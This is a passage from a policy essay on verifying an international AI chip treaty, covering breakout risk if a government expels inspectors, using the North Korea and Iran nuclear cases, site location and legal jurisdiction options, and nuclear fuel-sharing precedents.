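Article VII does not define "sufficient assurance", and the published error rates show why a definition matters. A detector that misses half of the runs under one disguise might deter a company but be useless against a state. If inspectors demanded near certainty today, they could hardly approve any large cluster of AI chips without rerunning its computations, and the system for doing that privately does not yet exist. Accepting less would be a political judgment of the kind that divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1963. A government could also claim to be unsure to shut down a rival's data centers, so the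 parties would need to agree on the standard of proof before considering any particular site.

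## What happens if a government expels the inspectors and keeps the chips?

Inspectors can stay in a declared data center only as long as the host government lets them. If the government orders them out, it still has the chips and a building with the power and cooling to run them, and outsiders can no longer see what the chips compute. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and kept its nuclear material.

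### North Korea's sealed fuel rods

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material in 1992. Inspectors soon found that the plutonium and waste North Korea presented did not come from the same batch of fuel, which suggested that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. It refused to let them into two sites where they expected to find more waste. In the spring of 1994, it unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon in a way that prevented inspectors from working out the reactor's history.

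That October, North Korea and the United States defused the crisis by signing the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze five nuclear facilities, including the reactor and the plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors and, in the meantime, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. About 8,000 used fuel rods stayed at Yongbyon. American and North Korean technicians packed them into 400 steel canisters and stored them in a pool next to the reactor (Hecker, 2004, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*). IAEA inspectors added seals and cameras.

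The freeze lasted eight years. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) confirms that nobody extracted plutonium at the frozen plant during that time. But the rods were still close enough to take there by truck.

In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program. The consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries from December. On 12 December, North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, proposed a meeting of experts instead.

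The IAEA recorded what followed almost day by day in *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). On 21 December, inspectors reported that the North Koreans had cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day, the North Koreans cut all the seals at the pool that held the rods, and by 24 December they had cut all those at the plutonium plant. After its staff came home, the IAEA reported that the North Koreans had covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while the inspectors watched. The last two inspectors left on 31 December.

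A country may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It apparently counted the notice it had given in March 1993, which it had suspended one day before the three months were up. The treaty's members issued no agreed statement on whether North Korea had validly withdrawn, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

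North Korean officials later said they had extracted the plutonium from all the rods between mid-January and the end of June 2003. When Hecker visited in January 2004, he found the pool empty but could not confirm that the plant had run. He cited an estimate that the rods could yield 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. Squassoni (2004), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, thought the rods held enough plutonium for five or six weapons. North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

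### A fast alarm and a slow response

The inspectors raised the alarm within a day of North Korea breaking the first seals. This was easy to detect, because North Korea had announced its intentions nine days earlier and cut the seals in front of the inspectors. The suspected enrichment program was harder to detect, and the warning about it came from the American government rather than the inspectors, whose access was mostly limited to declared facilities.

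The response was much slower. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 12 February 2003. On 9 April, the Council expressed concern, but China blocked an American attempt to condemn North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Balks at U.S. Bid to Condemn N. Korea* (2003). VOA News' *China, Russia Block UN Anti-North Korea Statement* (2003) reports that China and Russia blocked another statement on 2 July, and that a Russian diplomat said there was still time for diplomacy. By North Korea's account, it had finished extracting the plutonium a few days earlier. The Council imposed sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after the test.

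It is hard to know whether a faster response would have worked. Squassoni notes that the CIA thought North Korea might already have one or two nuclear weapons, which would have made an attack on Yongbyon very dangerous. Negotiations brought the inspectors back in July 2007, and they sealed the plants again. But North Korea ordered them out again in April 2009 and tested another bomb 41 days later.

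### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors left Iran because of an attack rather than an expulsion. Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of that month because it feared for their safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Iran then restricted their return. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November they had again inspected many of the undamaged facilities, but not the bombed sites. Since a second war began on 28 February 2026, they have been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

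Before the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities, although Iran would probably enrich it further before making a weapon. The agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it still could not verify where this uranium was. It had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted the material, but it does not claim that this has happened.

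In September 2026, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. When the Council met in October, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda. In November, they and Iran declared that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats against Iran had ended. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied the next day that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

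Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times reports that attacks on Iran have followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. A government with a register of its AI chips might well worry about who would read it, although the timing of the attacks does not show that inspectors helped anyone choose targets.

The attacks also made the inspectors' job harder. If a strike destroyed 99 percent of the chips in a data center with 100,000 H100s, the surviving 1,000 could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in 12 days. Inspectors who returned could compare serial numbers with the register to work out how many chips were missing, but they could hardly reconstruct what the chips had computed while the inspectors were away.

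### How far would the chips get?

If North Korea's account is true, it needed more than five months to extract the plutonium from its rods, and then it had to build a bomb. Chips need no such conversion. If a government seized a site with *N* H100-equivalents, the time to complete a training run of *C* FLOP would be

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r*),

where *r* is the speed of one chip, 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 2.8 hours. It would reach 5 × 10^26, the size of the largest runs of 2025, in about 58 days.

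The table shows how much computation such a site could do if the world responded as slowly as it did to North Korea. The count starts on 21 December 2002, the day inspectors reported the first broken seals.

| Event in the North Korean case | Days elapsed | FLOP performed by then | Runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last inspectors leave | 10 | 8.5 × 10^25 | 0.17 |
| IAEA board refers the case to the Security Council | 53 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 0.91 |
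| Security Council expresses concern | 109 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 1.9 |
| Security Council imposes sanctions | 1,393 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 24 |

The last row is too high because many of the chips would have worn out over nearly four years. But the first three rows still show that the Security Council would have received the case less than a week before the government finished a run as large as any in 2025.

A 10^24 FLOP run, which would take 2.8 hours, breaks the MIRI draft's rules. With 2025 algorithms, though, it would probably give the government nothing it could not already download, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. The 58-day figure is a better guide to the threat, but only if algorithms don't improve. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, two years would cut it to six and a half days.

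Several things would slow the government down. A run on 100,000 chips needs engineers with rare experience, and the operator's staff might refuse to help or leave the country. It also needs a large prepared dataset, good training algorithms and software that can coordinate so many machines. Most chips in so large a cluster would be busy less than half the time, and at 25 percent utilization the run would take 117 days instead of 58. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts at full load, so the government would have to keep a large power supply running, perhaps under attack. Broken chips would matter less. At the earlier example's rate of 2,500 failures a year, the site would lose about 400 chips in 58 days, although each failure could also interrupt the run.

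But a government could hire the engineers, collect the data and test the software before it expelled anyone. It could also start the forbidden run first and order the inspectors out only when they noticed. Either way, other governments would have less warning than the calculation suggests.

The government might not need to train a model at all. A large data center may hold models its customers have already trained, and a government that seized them could start running them on the chips the same day. It could also train them further, which usually takes much less computation than training a new model from scratch. The calculation does not cover this kind of breakout, for which the breakout time is close to zero.

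A finished model would also be hard to take away. One with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, so somebody could carry it out on a small drive. If other countries destroyed the chips on day 59, they would limit how many copies the government could run but be too late to prevent the training.

### Disabling a seized site

MIRI argues that consolidation also makes the chips easier to disable. According to the treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, governments could probably shut down most data centers without much harm to people nearby. This is one reason the draft treaty does not require sites to be far from cities.

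The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes escalating steps against anyone moving toward superintelligence, first sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of hardware. It cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries can deal with governments that seek dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and two wars have left the IAEA unable to find Iran's enriched uranium. Those cases show that a country suffers for resisting the rest of the world, but they don't show that other countries can stop a determined government in time.

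MIRI's argument is better on physical grounds. A canister of uranium can sit in a tunnel for years, whereas a working data center is large, fragile and dependent on power and cooling. Attackers could start with its electrical equipment. The IAEA (2026) told its board that in May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant then needed diesel generators for backup. But cutting the power only pauses the computation, because the host can repair the supply or move the chips. An attacker who wanted a lasting result would have to destroy the chips.

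Critics object that consolidation gives the host a ready-made stock of chips. How much this matters depends on how many chips the country already has in large data centers. If it moved 5,000 chips from small clusters into a site that had 100,000, it would shorten a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by less than three days. Consolidation could make much more difference in a country without large data centers. The same 5,000 chips would be of little use for a large run if they were scattered among 125 laboratories, but in one well-connected hall they could perform 10^24 FLOP in 56 hours.

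The site would also be a target for people with no role in enforcing the treaty, such as an enemy in an unrelated war or a terrorist group. They could cut off many users at once, including the small owners whom the treaty had required to move their chips there. If those owners had kept their machines, an attacker would have to hit many buildings to do the same damage.

Making the chips easier to destroy also creates a problem for MIRI's proposal, because it gives a government that fears attack more reason to keep some of them off the register. Iran's complaint about inspections is partly about this vulnerability. Under the MIRI draft, the fear would be reasonable because the agreement itself would provide for attacks on declared sites in extreme cases. Supporters can reply that large data centers are visible anyway, so a government gains little safety by refusing to declare them, but this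 reply is weaker for small clusters.

The threat to destroy a site would also be least credible against the two countries where it mattered most, the United States and China. They are the main centers of frontier AI development, and both have large nuclear arsenals. If either expelled the inspectors, the other would have to decide whether destroying data centers was worth the risk of nuclear war.

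### Giving others time to respond

The parties could limit the size of each site so that they would have time to act if a government seized one. Suppose they need 109 days to agree on a response and carry it out, which is how long the Security Council took to express concern about North Korea. They would have to limit each site to about 54,000 H100-equivalents to prevent a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, or to 107 to prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP.

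A government that seized one site would probably seize the others in its territory as well, and it could link them or truck the chips to one place. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole country, unless the parties are confident that moving or linking the chips would take longer than their response. A country with five million H100-equivalents would have to scrap about 99 percent of them to get down to 54,000. (Putting the sites in several countries would make it harder for one government to seize them all.)

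Slowing the connections between chips could delay a breakout without requiring any chips to be scrapped. If inspectors had divided a hall into groups of 16 chips, with very slow links between groups, the government would have to install faster cables and switches before it could start a large run. The breakout time would then depend mainly on how quickly it could rewire the hall. The government could shorten the delay by secretly buying the equipment in advance, so inspectors would have to watch for such purchases. Slow links would also make it harder to run very large models for ordinary customers. They would do little to stop the government from running any seized model that fit within one group.

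Limits on chip production take longer to work. By Hecker's estimate, North Korea's reactor produced about 6 kilograms of new plutonium a year after it restarted, so the country could build more weapons even after it had used up the old rods. A data center produces no chips, so if other countries cut off exports, a seized stock would gradually wear out and become obsolete, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out. That would matter in a standoff lasting several years, but not to a government that needed only 58 days.

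Destroying the chips before anyone can seize them is the surest remedy, but people would lose most of the AI services that consolidation is meant to preserve. The parties could instead destroy some of the chips and keep enough for the most valuable uses, using the formula for a seized site to calculate how much time each reduction would add. Chips that needed regular license renewals from other governments might stop working without an attack, if the host could not bypass the controls once it had sole control of the chips.

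These measures only provide time to respond, so the parties would also need to agree beforehand on how to use it. Under the MIRI draft, a withdrawing country would have to spend 12 months helping the others neutralize its large clusters. A government that planned to use the chips would have no reason to cooperate, but the long notice period would still make it harder to claim that a sudden expulsion was lawful. North Korea made such a claim by using up the last day of an old withdrawal notice.

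The parties could agree that certain acts would trigger penalties automatically, but they would need to define those acts carefully. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran because Iran had been bombed. A rule that imposed penalties whenever inspectors were absent for two days would have punished Iran for that withdrawal. North Korea argued that the freeze was part of its agreement with the United States, which it accused of breaking that agreement first. A chip treaty could avoid both problems by listing specific acts, such as cutting seals or refusing to let inspectors back in after an evacuation, and by stating that monitoring continues whatever happens to the parties' other agreements.

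Someone would have to decide whether a government had in fact expelled the inspectors. The MIRI draft's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so if either expelled them, it would help judge its own case. Each member could instead commit in advance to respond without a vote, for example by stopping exports of chips and spare parts within a day. Governments might accept that because it carries little risk of war, but it would not stop a training run already under way. Disabling the chips could stop the run, but that would mean attacking another country, and few governments would agree to do that automatically.

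## Where should the facilities sit, and whose law would govern them?

A site's location determines who could seize it and, for the most part, whose courts can order a search. Negotiators would have four main options. Each country could keep its chips at home under international inspection, a country with many chips could place some with its allies, or neutral countries could host them. The parties could also sign treaties that exempt a site from parts of the host's law, wherever it is.

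| | At home | In an allied or client state | In a neutral country | Under treaty immunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical control | The country that has the chips | The host | The host | The guest state inside the site, the host outside it |
| Courts that can order access | That country's | The host's, and the ally's if its companies run the site | The host's, and those of the operator's home country | The guest state's; the host's only with its consent |
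| In a dispute | Inspectors report to the treaty's council | The ally can withhold new chips, and the host can close the site | The host's courts decide, unless a treaty provides for arbitration | The two governments negotiate or go to arbitration |

Under all four options, the electricity would normally come from the host's grid, so the host could always stop the chips. A site with its own gas turbines would still need the host to let the gas through.

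### At home, under inspection

The MIRI draft mostly takes this option, since large data centers would stay where they are. Nuclear safeguards work the same way, and a chip treaty could copy the well-established legal position of the IAEA's inspectors. A country's safeguards agreement obliges it to let inspectors in, and a separate agreement from 1959 protects them while they are there. Countries that apply the 1959 agreement may not arrest inspectors on duty, seize their baggage or papers, or try them for what they do as part of the job. The agency's cameras and other property are exempt from search and confiscation. Austria similarly protects the agency's headquarters in Vienna, and Austrian police need the director general's consent to enter.

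The nuclear plant itself has no such protection. It stays under its owner's control and its country's courts, and inspectors who find something wrong can only report it. A country may also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. The agency protested, but the safeguards agreement allowed the withdrawal.

Chip inspectors would need legal immunity, above all for their records. Without it, a company suing a competitor could ask a judge for the inspectors' log of the competitor's training runs. But immunity would also prevent a company from suing an inspector who leaked its model, unless the inspectorate waived that immunity. Under the MIRI draft, many inspectors would work for governments rather than an agency, so the treaty would have to grant them immunity directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union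 did for their missile inspectors.

A country can take most disagreements about its safeguards agreement to arbitration, but not a finding by the IAEA's board that the agency cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material. A chip treaty would need a similar exception, because a large data center could finish a forbidden run before the arbitrators met.

### In allied or client states

The United States is already spreading chips among friendly countries for commercial and diplomatic reasons. In July 2026, it allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there to buy advanced chips without a license. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE*, reports that the Commerce Department cited the country's help against Iran. The main Emirati beneficiaries are G42, a state-backed AI company, and its cloud division,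 Core42.

Their access ends on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies by then or obtain a new approval. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). It might mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority of the shares. The US government cannot enter a data center in Abu Dhabi and switch off G42's chips, but it can block replacements, and the chips will wear out within a few years.

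Qatar's arrangement separates location from ownership more sharply. In November 2026, the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go into data centers owned by American companies, and the rest to Qatar's state-owned AI company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American courts order an American cloud provider to hand over data it controls in any country. A Qatari judge could send police to the data center that holds the data. If American and Qatari courts gave contradictory orders, the company would have to break one country's law.

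Hosting an ally's facilities also exposes a country to attack by that ally's enemies. EnterpriseAM reports that strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon Web Services' data center zones in the UAE, and that the company said in September it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of them. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it struck an Amazon site in Bahrain because the site had helped provide intelligence to the American military.

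This option would cause trouble in a treaty with China that limited chips by territory. Suppose each country could keep 54,000 H100-equivalents, the limit that would have given others 109 days to respond to a seizure. In November 2026, VOA reports, the United States and nine partners, including Qatar, the UAE and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Together, those ten countries could hold 540,000. China, which told reporters that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings, would hardly regard them as ten independent countries. Counting chips by owner or user would be fairer but harder, because a data center in Malaysia with a Malaysian owner, a Chinese tenant and American chips might count toward any of three countries' limits.

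### Malaysia and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced American chips, so many rent them abroad. In October 2023, the United States restricted exports of such chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The restriction did not expressly mention renting, and data centers then multiplied in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

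ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that rented chips abroad supply roughly a fifth of China's AI computing power and about a third of the power it can use to train its most advanced models, the latter equivalent to some 1.2 million H100s. The newsletter calls its model for these figures illustrative, and in April it had put the overall share at more than a third. The chips' location is clearer, as three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

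The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. Foreign data centers that already gave Chinese companies access to more than the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). BIS will decide case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh.

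A limit of 760 H100s is useful for slowing a rival but would be far too loose for the MIRI draft, because that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The rule also exempts chips that a customer uses only for recommender systems, which rank videos or products. ChinaTalk warns that this exemption could become a major loophole, because BIS would have to find out what the chips were computing.

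The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without this license, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. The difference makes some sense because American police and courts have authority in Virginia, while in Johor the United States has to rely on penalties and its control of future chip supplies. The US government's influence over American companies can also be enough without a rule. Before the rule came out, Oracle canceled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

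Even American lawyers are unsure whether BIS has the authority it claims. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export controls did not apply to renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for a law that would cover it. A treaty would have a sounder legal basis because Malaysia would have agreed to it.

For now, Malaysia has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister said that operators should comply, and his ministry had operators told not to serve seven companies blacklisted by the United States. Malaysia has a lot to lose, because data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). The industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity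 serves the Chinese market. The exact share is unknown because Malaysian law does not require data centers to name their users, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling as local AI sector braces for impact* points out.

Malaysia is considering a law that would require anyone planning a data center to disclose its operator, location and number of chips to the government, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use, trade minister says* (2026). BIS has begun compiling its own register. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. They are exempt if the user's parent company is American, but they must then report the type, number and destination of the chips every month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These reports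 contain much the same facts as the declarations in the MIRI draft, but only the US government would receive them.

### In a neutral country

If the United States and China put their chips in, say, Switzerland, neither could seize the other's without attacking the Swiss, but Switzerland could seize both. Its courts would also have to settle disputes over the chips, and courts often follow their own government's foreign policy. When Nicolás Maduro's government tried to withdraw about $1.9 billion of Venezuelan gold from the Bank of England, British courts ruled against it because Britain had recognized his rival, Juan Guaidó, as president. A country could lose control of its chips in the same way after a disputed election or a coup.

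Electricity supply is a more basic obstacle. If the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 all used as much power as H100s, the chips alone would draw about 10.5 gigawatts, while Switzerland uses about 6.5 on average. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but cooling would add to the total. Several neutral countries could share the load, though they would first have to build the data centers. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites estimates that a 100-megawatt project takes about 12 months in China and more than three years in the United States. Even 12 months is about three times the 120 days in the MIRI draft.

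Neutral ground is much more practical for a single small site. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center for rerunning customers' work. It is a candidate for neutral ground because both governments would need to trust it and it would hold only a small share of the world's chips.

### Under treaty immunities

A data embassy is a group of servers in one country that another country controls under a treaty. Estonia, which keeps many of its public records only in digital form, wanted copies abroad that would survive an invasion or a cyberattack. It signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* on 20 June 2017 and has kept backups of its core databases in Luxembourg since 2019. In the preamble, the two governments call the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, "not sufficient" for hosting data.

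The agreement gives the servers and the data immunity, and exempts the premises from search and requisition. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. The exact location is secret, and only people with clearance have access, according to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*. Luxembourg still provides the data center services, as one of its officials told Euronews (2019), and so remains responsible for practical matters such as power and cooling. It could therefore stop the servers without entering the premises, although that would defeat the purpose of the agreement. Estonia would lose little if this happened because it has the original data at home, but a country that kept most of its AI chips in a data embassy would lose the use of them.

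Saudi Arabia proposed a more ambitious arrangement in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025. The consultation closed the next month, and any final law could differ. Under the draft, a foreign government could run a data center in Saudi Arabia for its own use and under its own law, if the two countries signed an agreement. A company could also run one for its customers under the law of a foreign country that had signed such an agreement. Under a third option, the data center would stay under Saudi law, but a chosen foreign country's law would govern the customers' data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce orders from that country's courts.

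Immunity from the host country's law does not give the guest state full control of a facility. A French company might run a data center near Riyadh under French law, but the land and power would still be Saudi. If the chips were Nvidia's, American export law would also apply, because it follows the chips and can make even a foreign operator liable for what its tenants do (Mondaq, 2026).

Immunities could also make a chip treaty harder to verify. A rule that keeps out the host's police would also keep out inspectors unless the treaty made an exception for them. Ordinary embassies already pose this problem on a small scale. Three standard servers, with 24 H100s in total, would fit in an embassy's basement and could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 months. The host could not legally search the building. A treaty would need to ban such clusters from embassies or require each embassy's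 government to consent to inspection in advance.

### Taiwan's safeguards

The factories that make most of the world's advanced chips are in Taiwan, which China claims and would not accept as a party to a treaty. The IAEA has dealt with the same difficulty since 1971. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but lost its IAEA membership in December 1971, when the agency followed the UN in recognizing Beijing as China's only representative. That month, Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement. The agency has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear material under that agreement and an earlier one, while describing its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental.

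The arrangement has lasted because it leaves Taiwan's status open, and because the United States supplied much of Taiwan's nuclear technology and could withdraw its support. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected, the United States pressured Taiwan into ending a secret weapons program that safeguards inspections alone had not stopped.

Taiwan could make a similar agreement on chips with the United States and the new inspectorate. TSMC would open its production records, which inspectors need in order to check other countries' declarations, and nobody would have to recognize Taiwan as a state. But China would have to trust inspections that depended heavily on the United States, its main rival. China had little reason to fear Taiwan's power reactors, whereas an undercount at TSMC could hide a large American stock of chips. Taiwan would probably refuse to admit Chinese inspectors.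 China and Taiwan might both accept staff from other countries, if the treaty let the inspectorate send them.

### Countries without chips

Most countries have few AI chips and would have to use someone else's. Whether the host would let them keep using the chips during a dispute matters more than how far away the chips are. Distance is seldom a serious problem. A signal needs at least 60 milliseconds to travel through 6,000 kilometers of fiber and back, a delay that a person waiting for a chatbot would hardly notice.

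If chips stayed at home, these countries would avoid the costs of hosting but would still depend on the present owners. They could also lose the few chips they have. A country with one university cluster of 40 H100s might not want to build a secure facility for it, and would then have to send the chips abroad, where they would be subject to another country's courts. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining. This offer would be worth much more if the treaty guaranteed a specific amount of computing power that the host could not withdraw.

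Allied hosts do better financially, as Malaysia and the UAE have, but their larger partner can change the terms. Analysts who spoke to The Business Times expect the November rule to shift Malaysia's data centers toward American customers. Putting the facilities in a neutral country would give that country influence and jobs. Everyone else would gain only if the host were less likely than Washington or Beijing to cut them off, and a small host might give in to pressure from either.

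Treaty immunities would offer countries without chips the most control, but they are the hardest to obtain. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, calls it "a big ask" to run sensitive work on another country's territory where the host cannot see it. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thinks such arrangements for government data will depend on reciprocity. Estonia and Luxembourg are both members of the EU and NATO, but a poor country with no data centers has less to offer in return. It would also need to pay for a second site, because keeping data in only one place is risky, as Amazon's customers in the UAE have found.

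## Could countries hold the chips jointly, as they have tried with nuclear fuel?

A country might be more willing to use chips abroad if it owned a share of them and had a say in running the site. Governments have discussed similar arrangements for nuclear fuel since 1946, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but they have set up only a few.

### The plans of 1946

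In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how the world could control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that inspection alone would fail if each country ran its own plants. Peaceful and military work followed much the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant of the time might need 300 inspectors. Good engineers would not want what the consultants called an "immense and dreary task", and inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were watching.

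They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, and run the enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Countries could still operate research reactors, and later power reactors, with fuel leased from the Authority. Anyone else who mined uranium or built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose, so inspectors would only have to find the mine or the plant to prove a violation.

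Consolidating AI chips gives inspectors the same advantage against undeclared clusters, but they must still determine whether the owners of declared chips are using them for permitted work, which is the kind of inspection the consultants wanted to avoid. To follow their plan more closely, an international body would have to run the large data centers itself.

The consultants did not think guards could stop a host country from seizing the Authority's plants. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have those on theirs.

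Bernard Baruch presented an American plan based on this work to the United Nations that June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. There would be even less time if a country seized a large data center.

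The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as Smith (1946) reported in an American diplomatic telegram. The United States, which had the only bombs, would give them up only after a system of control was working, so the Soviet Union was being asked to accept that system while its rival still had its bombs.

A better compromise on the order of steps might not have produced an agreement. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The talks had failed by the end of the decade.

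### Why later plans came to little

Interest returned in the 1970s, after India tested a nuclear device and the oil crisis led governments to expect many more reactors. Between 1975 and 1977, the IAEA studied regional centers where several countries would share fuel plants, mainly for extracting plutonium. It found the idea technically sound but warned that sensitive technology could spread, that the sites would need protection and that the host country might obstruct its partners. Three more international efforts, the last ending in 1987, also failed to produce a joint system.

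The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), by an independent group of experts, attributes these failures mainly to disagreement over what a government had to promise before it could take part. Countries that wanted to use plutonium as fuel also worried that foreign suppliers would cut them off. Then orders for new reactors slowed, and the problem seemed less urgent.

The IAEA's director general had appointed the group in 2004. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser 2009) describes the renewed debate as largely a response to the risk that more countries would acquire enrichment and plutonium plants. The group judged each possible arrangement by whether it kept countries from making weapons and whether it gave them a reliable supply. The first test covers theft and diversion, the spread of know-how, secret parallel programs, and the expulsion of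 partners' staff by the host country.

These tests often conflict, because the more a supplier can withhold fuel from a country it suspects, the less that country can rely on the supplier.

The group also found that most customers already had a reliable supply. Over two years, one Finnish nuclear plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A utility with that much choice has little reason to pay for a share in a new plant. Buyers of AI chips have much less choice, because Nvidia designs most of the chips and the American government decides who may import them. Countries that cannot get chips might therefore want a joint facility more than the Finnish utility did, but the countries that have the chips would still need a reason to share them.

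Legal rights were another obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, so the group thought a compulsory system would change the treaty's basic bargain, and it preferred voluntary arrangements. No comparable treaty gives countries a right to AI chips, so a compulsory system for chips would be legally simpler, though it would probably be no more popular.

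### How the working arrangements divide control

Four joint arrangements for nuclear fuel were set up. They differ in who owns the facility or fuel, who has the technology and who decides on supply.

| | Ownership | Technology | Decisions on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | British, Dutch and German partners | Shared among the three countries | The company, with political oversight by the three governments |
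| Eurodif | France and four partners | France only | France ran the plant; each partner had a share of the output |
| Angarsk center | Russia, with smaller shares for Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia | Russia only | Russia runs the plant; shareholders have access to its output |
| IAEA fuel bank | The IAEA owns the fuel | None to share | The IAEA, under conditions its board approved |

Urenco enriches uranium in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. The three countries set it up in the early 1970s mainly to share costs, but the arrangement also eased political worries about enrichment in Germany. The first German-owned capacity was in the Netherlands, in a joint plant with an international staff. Managers run the business, while a committee of the three governments decides matters such as security, customers and technology transfers.

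After a reorganization in 1993, Urenco designed its plants in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and did its research in Germany. A country that left could keep running the plant on its territory but would have trouble building new centrifuges. The chip industry already divides its work among countries in a similar way, so a country that seized a data center could run the chips but could rarely replace them.

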